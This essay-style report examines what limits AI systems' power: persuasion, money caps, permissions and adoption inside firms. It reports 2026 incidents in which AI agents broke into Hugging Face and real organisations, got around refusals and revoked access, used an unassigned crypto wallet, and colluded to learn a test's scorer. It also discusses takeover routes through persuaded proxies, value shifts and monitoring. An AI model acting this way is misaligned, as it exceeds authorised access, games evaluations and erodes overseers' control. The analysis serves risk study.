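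Campaigns often persuaded voters many months before an election, but the effect faded before election day. Close to the election, the same methods rarely had even an immediate effect. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to strong party loyalty and to how much voters have already heard, since by then most people have taken in all the information they care to keep.

AI's advantage over human experts may therefore matter little in a general election. AI moved people about 55 per cent further than elite debaters did in the experiments on attitudes, but increasing a near-zero effect by 55 per cent still leaves it near zero. However, the field experiments did not test AI, and few campaigns can offer every voter a patient 14-minute conversation.

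Persuasion works better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters cannot use party labels to choose. It can also work in a general election if a campaign finds voters it can persuade. The canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to identify these voters, then concentrated on them. According to a research brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017), this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

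This kind of targeting is expensive for people and could be much cheaper for AI systems, which can vary their arguments systematically and compare the results. They would still need enough people to talk to. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), which had not been peer reviewed, predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult even when AI use is widespread, partly because most people will keep following little political news.

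### Whether a few converts would be enough

An AI system might not need to change public opinion if it could win over a few powerful people. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that persuasion only slightly better than that of the best humans would be enough to take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a country, so an AI system could choose ambitious people as proxies and help them do the same.

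One objection is that these leaders still depended on others. The essay answers that they had enough power to order the building of weapons and infrastructure. Another objection is that they were lucky, since most people with such ambitions fail. The essay replies that an AI system could support many proxies at once, wait for a crisis and concentrate on those who made progress.

In the debate behind the essay, the author's opponent thought that power resembles an efficient market. When somebody finds a new way to gain power, others notice and push back. This is a serious problem for the plan to back many proxies, because each attempt risks being caught.

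Suppose that each attempt has a probability q of succeeding and a probability d of exposing the whole plan, and that the AI system continues until one or the other happens. Its chance of success is

q/(q + d)

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and one in 1,000 leads to exposure, an AI system has at most about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before it is exposed, however many attempts it makes. Better persuasion raises that limit only if it makes success more likely relative to exposure, so the argument depends on how secretly an AI system could work as well as on how persuasive it is.

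The experiments on persuasion give little evidence about either probability. They measured average effects on ordinary people, and an average near zero is compatible with a few dramatic conversions. The essay cites users who have damaged their lives while suffering from delusions they developed with chatbots, and the campaign to save GPT-4o showed that people will organise on a model's behalf. But nobody has shown that an AI system can choose a particular powerful person and convert them.

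In the essay, the most worrying targets are the heads of AI companies, because their products write code for much of the world and talk to almost a billion people. Persuading one of them would give an AI system far more power than any realistic cap on its money could withhold. But they are surrounded by colleagues, directors and security staff, and have more reason than most people to suspect that an AI system might manipulate them.

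A reader of the essay asked what an AI system would do with this power if it could not run the economy without people. Another replied that it could persuade everyone that AI was safe and speed up the building of robots that would make people unnecessary. The AI system would have to keep people persuaded for years, and many of them could change their minds in that time.

### Changing values a little

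AI systems could also influence the future without taking control of anything. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace (2024) points out that people's tastes and customs change all the time. An AI system with unusual values could write about them, make videos, or quietly take them for granted while talking to billions of people. In her deliberately silly example, a system that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X could promote them with a flag, an emoji or a new slang word.

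Grace argues that for most AI systems this would be a better bet than hiding their values and hoping to take over the world later. Gaining 1 per cent of the world might let an AI system shape 1 per cent of the future in expectation, so taking everything has no obvious extra benefit. If she is right, attempts to change human values could begin well before AI systems are capable of a takeover, and would be easier to notice than a secret plan.

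The campaign experiments are weaker evidence against this argument than they first seem, because they mostly concern choices on which voters have party loyalties and hear from both sides. Few people have a settled view about slang or stripes, and an AI system may face little organised opposition on such matters.

Lasting change is harder to establish. An effect of 1.9 points after several months could matter across a whole population, but it came from a conversation designed to persuade. A passing assumption in an answer about cooking would probably have a smaller effect. A fashion can also spread from person to person after the AI stops promoting it. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not test the effect of passing assumptions or this kind of spread.

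Whether such changes would be harmful depends on the values. Grace suggests that if people enjoy talking to each other and AI slightly alters the symbols they use, everyone might benefit. One reader of her essay added that the danger is much greater if the AI is never satisfied and tries to make people spend all their time on stripes. Grace says she has not thought the argument through in detail.

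### What reach costs

How much a money cap restricts persuasion depends mainly on whether AI systems have to pay to reach people. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, including only about $0.05 to run the AI. Offering a $1 reward lowered the total to $2.64, and recruiting on Prolific, a site for paid surveys, cost $2.39.

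They assumed that 5 per cent of these conversations would produce a lasting change of mind, the same rate as in their own survey experiment about a month later. The table applies that rate to a budget of $1,000. Its last row shows what $1,000 would buy if the AI paid nothing for its audience and had only its running costs to cover.

| How the AI finds people | Cost per conversation | Conversations for $1,000 | People persuaded |
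|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 272 | 14 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 379 | 19 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 418 | 21 |
| Free audience | $0.05 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The paid routes come to $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues estimate $100 for conventional video advertisements, but they assumed that advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of their experimental effect in the real world, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The typical expert they consulted estimated 14 per cent for advertisements, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter and make the chatbot much more expensive than advertising.

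It is also hard to reach more people through paid advertising. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered a reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

Reach matters so much because audiences vary in size far more than messages vary in persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* notes that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive. A human campaign with twice the audience would more than offset AI's 55 per cent advantage over elite debaters.

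AI systems can reach some audiences without paying for their attention. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to comment on more than 1,000 posts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Depending on the method, 9 to 18 per cent of the AI comments earned the mark that forum users give when a comment changes their view, compared with 3 per cent of human comments. However, people who ask for counter-arguments are unusually open to them.

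A popular chatbot has an even larger audience. Six leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. If 1 per cent of those users had one conversation as effective as those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots would change about 60,000 minds in a day, slightly more than the nationwide advertising campaign. They would do this without spending any money. The changes would favour one side only if the models favoured the same side and their developers approved or failed to notice.

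### Where a money cap restricts persuasion

AI systems can persuade more people without handling money if somebody else provides the audience, as chatbot operators and open forums already do. Reaching most other audiences depends on advertising, or on platforms that may demand proof of identity before anyone can post.

A tighter cap would reduce persuasion roughly in proportion wherever AI systems pay to reach people. Halving a $1,000 budget would cut the number of people persuaded through Meta advertisements from about 14 to 7. A tighter cap would have no effect on a chatbot that already has users. To find out which case is more typical, researchers could give AI agents different advertising budgets, let them all also use free channels, and measure what people did over the following months.

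The donation experiment shows that AI systems can persuade people to give money, at least in small amounts. A spending cap would stop an agent from using the proceeds to reach more people, but a supporter could pay for that instead. At the price that Chen and colleagues paid, one supporter with $1 million to spend could buy about 270,000 conversations. A ban on AI agents buying political advertising would not stop a supporter from buying them.

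## Using permissions AI systems already have

A permission is access or authority that somebody has already granted to an AI system. An AI agent with a permission can act on its own, whereas one that has persuaded a stranger must still wait for that person to act. Besides authority to spend money, a company might give an agent permission to read customer records, change code, send messages, start other agents or act in the company's name. *How to Count AIs* proposes AI-run companies, in which an agent acting in the company's name could apply for loans.

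An agent's access (what a computer system lets it do) can differ from its authority (what its principal has agreed to). *How to Count AIs* opens with an imaginary household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". Three months later the FBI arrives, because the assistant and its helpers have been using neighbouring networks, including a defence contractor's. The assistant had access to the contractor's network, but the user had agreed only to a faster connection, and nobody had authorised the assistant to use that network.

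### Why permissions have no fixed price

An agent with £1,000 can buy about £1,000 worth of goods, but the effect it can have by using a permission depends on what the permission gives access to. Suppose an agent that may edit an online shop's price list enters £2 instead of £20 for a product, and the shop sells 50,000 of them before anyone notices. The shop loses £900,000, although the agent has spent nothing. At a shop that sold only 50, the same mistake would cost £900.

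Unlike money, a permission can be used repeatedly without running out. An agent that reads a file today can read it again tomorrow. A bank can enforce a monthly spending limit by adding up payments, but files read, messages sent and databases deleted have no common unit in which to add them up. People also tend to grant permissions to get a job done and rarely sell them, so they have no market price to help them judge how much they are giving away.

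Barings, a 233-year-old London bank, collapsed in 1995 because one employee misused the powers his job gave him. Nick Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore. Barings had authorised him to carry out clients' orders and to profit, at little risk, from price differences between exchanges. He made large bets on Japanese markets instead and hid the losses in an account meant for correcting errors. He could do this because he also supervised the staff who settled and recorded his trades. When he needed cash to keep the bets open, London sent him hundreds of millions of pounds. He lost £827 million, and the Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

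Leeson was not especially rich, and a limit on his personal wealth would have changed nothing. An AI agent with the same access could have caused the same loss without owning anything. Barings could have stopped him by having someone else record his trades. It could also have refused to send the cash, so a limit on money would have worked if it had applied to the bank's money rather than his own.

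### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

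The incident began with permissions that OpenAI had granted the agents. These were the minimum they needed to install software, but they also let the agents exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended. The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's internal systems, and some recognised this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running code there would be unauthorised. When another agent told it to go ahead, it treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to grant it. Some agents refused to take part.

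After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had breached three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The models had no authorisation to enter the three organisations' systems. Most of the time, they treated the real systems as part of a simulation.

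In the third case, in June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that researchers routinely use the portal for aggregate statistics, and that the agent got around a refusal to give it certain information. The agent had ordinary access only to the public statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told the Australian government what the agent had obtained.

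| Incident | Money | What the agents gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No payments reported | Administrator control of parts of the company's systems, credentials and limited private data | About three days |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | No payments reported | A company's credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data | Not reported |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Tried to get money, failed and found a free alternative | Its malicious software ran on 15 systems, and it obtained a security company's credentials and further access | Software online for about an hour; length of further access not reported |
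| Anthropic: research model | No payments reported | Access to a company's application | Until the model realised that the company was real and stopped |
| Medicare portal | No payments reported | Aggregate statistics, file names and parts of internal program files and settings | OpenAI found no ongoing access |

Only Mythos 5 is known to have looked for money, and failing to get any delayed it but did not stop it. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that in another OpenAI test, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it for a purchase its task required. To cover that wallet, a limit would have had to apply to all the money the agent controlled, not just its assigned budget, and whoever enforced it would have had to know that the agent had got into the wallet.

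These incidents are better evidence of what AI agents can do than of how often they do it. In all three cases, the developers ran the models without the safeguards their public products usually have. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test.

### Compute that developers paid for

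In most of these cases the agents spent no money of their own, but their developers paid for the compute. OpenAI reports that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the Hugging Face attack. The agents also pooled compute from separate test runs by sharing their work. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agent that organised much of the cheating had the same task as the agent that started the message board but a larger budget. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

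A tighter limit on compute might therefore have made the attack smaller or shorter, and OpenAI might have lost few useful results by setting one. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. A test of new models has to include some problems that older ones failed, but OpenAI could have stopped agents that made no progress.

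This is an argument for limiting running costs, not for a cap on the agents' own money.

### How far access can be withdrawn

A second reply is that people can withdraw permissions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company then rebuilt the affected systems, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI says that the attack did not improve the agents' test scores.

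Withdrawing access did not always work, however. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the internal service they had misused. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again. In a separate case, Financiarul reports that an OpenAI model kept its access to an organisation's internal system after somebody reversed its changes. It downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data.

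It also matters who tries to withdraw the access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki's moderators could only remove what the agents wrote, and when they began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI, which could stop the agents from running, had probably done so.

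People can withdraw access only once they know about it. The Medicare breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security staff first saw the email the next day. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had breached, and neither had noticed the breach.

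The last reply is that access for a few days is not lasting power. As far as the published accounts show, none of these agents ended up with money, servers or authority that would let it do more the following month. Leeson's position did not give him lasting power either, since he lost it when Barings failed and then went to prison. But the bank stayed ruined, and a company cannot take back data that an agent has already passed to an outsider. Permissions can clearly let an agent cause a single large, irreversible effect, but there is much less evidence that AI systems can use them to build up power over time.

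### Whether a limit on permissions would be tighter

In the formula from the first section, permissions are part of x, AI systems' means other than money. The table compares a tenfold cut in money with a tenfold cut in x, using the earlier example in which money is at 100 and x is at 10,000.

| r | Power before any cut | After a tenfold cut in money | After a tenfold cut in other means |
|---|---|---|---|
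| −1 | 198 | 20 | 182 |
| approaching 0 | 1,000 | 316 | 316 |
| 1 | 5,050 | 5,005 | 550 |

Limiting other means is most effective where money is easy to replace, which is also where a money cap does almost nothing. Limiting both would cap power for any value of r, because P is a kind of average of m and x, so it can't exceed the larger of them. But limiting permissions would restrict only part of x, since AI advisers can influence people without access to any account.

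A tenfold cut in permissions also has no clear meaning outside the formula, because permission to change one bank's records may matter more than permission to read a thousand public websites. A regulator could require a company to list which systems each agent may enter, whether it may change anything there, and which actions need a person's approval. These rules can be strict, but nobody can add them up into a total for all AI systems.

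Anthropic's incidents suggest that limits on permissions are more effective than limits on money. If the internet connection had been closed, as Anthropic believed it was, the models could not have reached any of the three organisations. Barring the models from having any money would probably not have prevented any of the breaches, since even Mythos 5 managed without money.

The Hugging Face attack is less encouraging, because OpenAI had already denied the agents internet access and contact with each other, and they got around those limits. A stricter list of permissions would not have helped unless OpenAI had also enforced it better. Money caps need enforcement too, but a bank that refuses a payment is usually outside the agent's reach, whereas the OpenAI agents were able to attack the systems meant to confine them.

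### What tighter permissions would cost

Restricting permissions can remove much of the reason for using an agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that people who delegate a coding task do not intend to review the result line by line. They also describe a model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI saves the most work when it can carry out several steps in a row, because a person then has to check only the last one. A rule that requires approval partway through interrupts those steps and reduces the saving.

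Suppose a job has 20 steps and would take a person 60 minutes. If an agent does all of it and the person spends 5 minutes checking the result, delegation saves 55 minutes. If the person must also approve every step, at 2 minutes each, it saves only 15. If the person approves only the two steps that change the company's live systems, it saves 51. Most of the approval time in the second case is therefore spent on steps that could do little harm. But somebody has to identify the dangerous steps in advance, and in the Hugging Face case, permission to install software would probably have looked harmless.

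Monitoring an agent, instead of making it ask for approval, lets it keep working while a person or another system watches. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stronger controls still take time and money. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research after the incident, including a pause in some of its training. Examining what agents have already done can also be expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models.

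Some safeguards may barely reduce an AI system's usefulness. Millions of people already find ChatGPT useful with the software and instructions that made OpenAI's models much less likely to compromise systems in a test. However, OpenAI designed that test after the incident. These safeguards also work partly by changing what a model tries to do, so they may be less reliable with a model that persistently tries to get around them.

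### How a money cap affects permissions

AI systems can gain permissions without handling money. Companies connect agents to their email, code or customer records because the agents are useful, and each connection adds to the permissions AI systems hold in total. This growth depends on people's willingness to grant access, except where agents take it without authorisation.

As far as the published accounts show, a tighter money cap would not have reduced what the agents achieved at Hugging Face or on the Medicare portal. It might have mattered in the wallet case, where the agent needed to buy something. An experiment could test this by giving otherwise identical agents a small or large budget and narrow or broad permissions, in all four combinations. If the budget mattered only for agents with narrow permissions, that would suggest permissions can replace money.

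Permissions are also among the easiest ways to get what money buys. An agent allowed to use a company's servers has compute without paying for it, and one allowed to sign contracts can commit the company to renting more. A cap on unapproved spending would cover that contract only if whoever enforced the cap counted a promise to pay as spending.

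## Value created inside firms that use AI at scale

Companies give AI agents access to their code and customer records because they expect the agents' work to be worth more than it costs. When the work is worth more, the company has more money to spend on AI and a reason to give the agents more to do. AI systems could come to shape much of what large companies do without ever having authority to spend money.

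### Value created, captured and controlled

Suppose an insurance company uses AI agents to process claims and saves $10 million a year in wages. It pays $2 million of this to the AI's developer. Competition forces it to pass on $3 million to customers through lower premiums, and its shareholders keep the other $5 million. All of the value the agents created goes to people and companies.

None of these amounts measures the agents' power. If the board decides by itself to spend the $5 million on a new office, AI has made the insurer richer but has gained no say in what the insurer does. If the board instead approves whatever investment an AI system proposes, the system controls the $5 million, as in the earlier fund manager example. The insurer's accounts could look the same in both cases, because they do not record who made the decision.

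AI systems can also gain control without creating much value. An agent that chooses which insurance claims to investigate might save the insurer no more money than the clerk it replaced, but it would still determine which customers wait months for their money.

### How a company's budget can expand AI's role

The insurer might begin with agents that handle simple claims. Once these have paid for themselves, the insurer spends some of the savings on agents that help set premiums, and later on agents that choose repair firms. Managers approve every purchase, and the agents' own spending limit stays at zero.

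A simple formula describes the growth of the company's AI budget. If the budget is K in year t, each dollar brings a net gain of g, and the company puts a share f of that gain back into AI, then

K(t+1) = K(t)·(1 + f·g)

If each dollar spent on AI work brings a gain of 50 cents and the company reinvests half of that gain, the budget grows by 25 per cent a year, or about ninefold in ten years. The formula does not include money held by the AI systems themselves. In practice, g would fall as the company used up the easiest savings, and growth would stop when an extra dollar of AI work no longer brought a gain.

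A company can spend more on AI without giving AI systems more control. An insurer, for example, could buy ten times as much AI translation and still make every important decision itself. AI systems gain control when managers stop checking work that seldom goes wrong, to free up time for other things. Most of the decisions managers hand over this way are too small for anyone to seek advice on, such as which claim to open first. But a large company makes millions of these decisions, so together they can matter more than the few that reach the board.

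### How much work Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on AI work inside a company, although it produced most of them itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposed tracking how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute.

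Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

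Anthropic based this index on Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI systems evaluate AI work is risky. A person still chooses the task and can reject the result, while Claude chooses much of how the task is done, so the 26 per cent, even if accurate, is not Claude's share of the decisions.

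Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company thinks it is an underestimate, partly because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code.

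Anthropic's report also has some evidence on judgement, which matters more for control. The company's staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model from November 2025 did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best from April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who always deferred to Claude would therefore probably have done worse, but one who could tell when she was going wrong would have gained from asking it.

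In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents controlled nearly every step, including the design of every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

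### An outside check on Anthropic's figures

METR has checked some of this from outside, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees from mid-August to late October 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI assistance caused much of the speedup. The blogger thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main estimate that benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

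Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The speed-up might also be limited to tasks with clear instructions and measures of success.

The employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If each researcher did 12 times as much, something else must have held overall progress to about double. People may instead overestimate how much AI helps them. Bhati's review of coding agents describes an early-2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced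 developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19 per cent longer with it. Tools have changed a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates.

METR also looked at how independently AI systems worked. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remained in control and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. According to KSL, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change.

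### Why output grows more slowly than AI work

Evidence from other companies shows the same gap between how much AI does and how much gets finished. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the time developers had adopted autonomous agents, they were recording 180 per cent more changes to their code, but the number of projects had risen by only 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent.

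Anthropic uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain this kind of gap. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With s at 2.8 (an increase of 180 per cent) and an overall factor of 1.3, p is about 0.36. This would mean that writing code was only about a third of the work of producing a release, and that releases would rise by just 56 per cent even if writing code took no time. The calculation is rough because the number of releases also depends on how much new software people want.

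The rest of the job includes reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Bhati cites a study of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents in which only 44 per cent of the agents' code remained in the version that users saved. Counting lines written by AI would therefore exaggerate its contribution in many of those sessions. Google studied its own review process and found that a programmer spends about 60 minutes getting the average change through review.

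AI developers face similar delays. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main limit on further progress.

As long as people do the reviewing, these bottlenecks slow AI's expansion inside companies and keep people involved in decisions. But bottlenecks are expensive, so companies have a strong reason to automate the reviewing too.

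### Companies that limit what they spend on AI

Money also limits how much firms can use AI. A short question to a chatbot might use a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but an agent's task can use millions, because the model processes the whole history again at every step. Tom's Hardware's *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* gives a rough example of a business report that costs $1 to produce. Having an agent update it every 15 minutes would cost $96 a day, or $2,880 in a 30-day month. At $10 per update, the monthly bill would be $28,800.

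These bills became more visible in April 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and most other providers began charging for their main products by use. Tom's Hardware reports that Uber, Microsoft, Amazon, Walmart and many other companies have since curbed their spending on AI. Bhati also cites a FinOps Foundation survey of specialists in controlling technology costs, which found that 98 per cent now manage spending on AI, up from 31 per cent two years earlier. These figures don't show how many companies have reduced that spending.

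This is good evidence that money restricts AI work inside firms. But that money belongs to the deployer and pays for running costs, so a cap on the agents' own money would not limit it.

Companies set these limits to protect their profits, so the limits don't reliably restrain AI power. Suppose the insurer keeps buying AI work until another dollar spent saves less than a dollar. If a better model doubles the savings from each task, the same rule will allow a larger budget. The rule prevents wasteful spending, but it doesn't prevent profitable AI work that shifts control away from people. A regulator could keep a limit on running costs fixed as AI became more profitable, but that limit would also block a lot of useful and harmless work.

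Running costs probably constrain some firms more than others. A retailer has to weigh its AI bill against other uses of the money, whereas improving AI is the main business of a company like Anthropic. According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a lack of new algorithmic ideas would significantly slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI, by contrast, calls compute a limiting factor and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

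### Money, risk and human attention

Bhati argues that companies should weigh cost, reliability and human attention together when deciding how much autonomy to give AI agents. He proposes a control system that would allocate models, repeated attempts, tests and human review based on each task's risk and the company's budget. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works as a whole, but the idea helps explain why a larger budget may change nothing.

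Suppose a company could give its agents any number of similar tasks each week, within three limits.

| Limit | Available each week | Needed for each task | Most tasks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for running costs | $10,000 | $5 | 2,000 |
| Human attention | 200 hours of review | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| Risk | 1 serious error on average | 0.1 per cent chance of one | 1,000 |

Risk limits the company to 1,000 tasks, so doubling its budget would not let it do more. If better testing cut the chance of a serious error to 0.04 per cent, risk would allow 2,500 tasks, but reviewers would have time for only 1,200. If reviewers then cut their average time per task from 10 minutes to 4, they could check 3,000, and money would become the binding limit, at 2,000. Evidence that money is the binding limit at one company is therefore weak evidence that it is at another, or at the same company a year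 later.

Human attention is especially important for AI power because people need it to notice and reverse bad decisions. It is also hard to expand. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, making more than a billion decisions over the month. Automatic monitoring checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people. Engineers also see the work of agents they supervise.

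A company can save attention by reviewing only risky work closely, as Bhati recommends. But, as in the earlier 20-step job, somebody must first pick out the risky parts. If an AI system does this, it controls what people see.

AI systems can also do the reviewing. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. In a test on past website incidents, the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. This improves safety, but Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it, since the two may miss the same mistakes. The scarcity of human attention limits AI power only where humans alone can do the reviewing, and companies are working hard to find alternatives.

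### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decisions like these could eventually cost humanity its influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system plans this or seeks power. The argument has six steps, and the middle steps are the strongest.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societal systems currently give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees that this will continue. They acknowledge that such systems have also produced slavery, seizures of property and genocide.

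The systems usually work as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also influence them simply by being needed. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A company that nobody will work for cannot operate, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and employed.

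On this argument, people lose much of this influence if AI systems replace human labour and thought. A strike does not stop a factory that runs without workers, and a boycott by people without wages has little effect. Most of the disagreement is about this step. One objection is that retired people do little paid work, yet they keep their property and have considerable political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and that we have never seen what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

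They then argue that AI systems may act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. If a company profits when customers overspend, some employees may refuse to take part or may warn the press. An AI system that designs offers to maximise sales might do neither. This is plausible, but it depends on how developers train their models, and a model could be more willing to refuse than a frightened employee.

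The fifth step connects the three systems. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to influence public opinion and lobby for weaker rules, which helps it replace more workers. Voters might still use the state to protect their jobs or incomes, so this step works only if the companies' influence grows faster than voters' resistance.

The final step is that people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes if all these systems drift away from human interests together. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which people remain wealthy but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, from an extreme one in which people cannot afford land, energy or food. The evidence from inside firms bears mainly on the milder version, and none of it yet resembles the extreme one. It shows AI systems doing more of the work at some companies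 while people still choose the goals.

People could also lose influence without AI systems gaining meaningful power. If ten companies each automate because the other nine have, they may end up with an outcome that no person or AI system chose. If the AI systems could not have steered the companies to a different outcome, their ability to bring about outcomes has grown less than human influence has shrunk. A harmful loss of control could therefore be under way even if total AI power were low.

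### Whether owners can take the work back

The most obvious objection is that the owners of AI systems capture the gains and can switch the systems off. The insurer's shareholders receive $5 million a year from its AI agents. If the board comes to dislike the agents' decisions, it can cancel the contract and rehire the clerks.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition makes this hard. They argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand over more control, and that people who resist the pressure will eventually be replaced by people who do not. They add that companies will stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, so fewer people will be able to take the work back.

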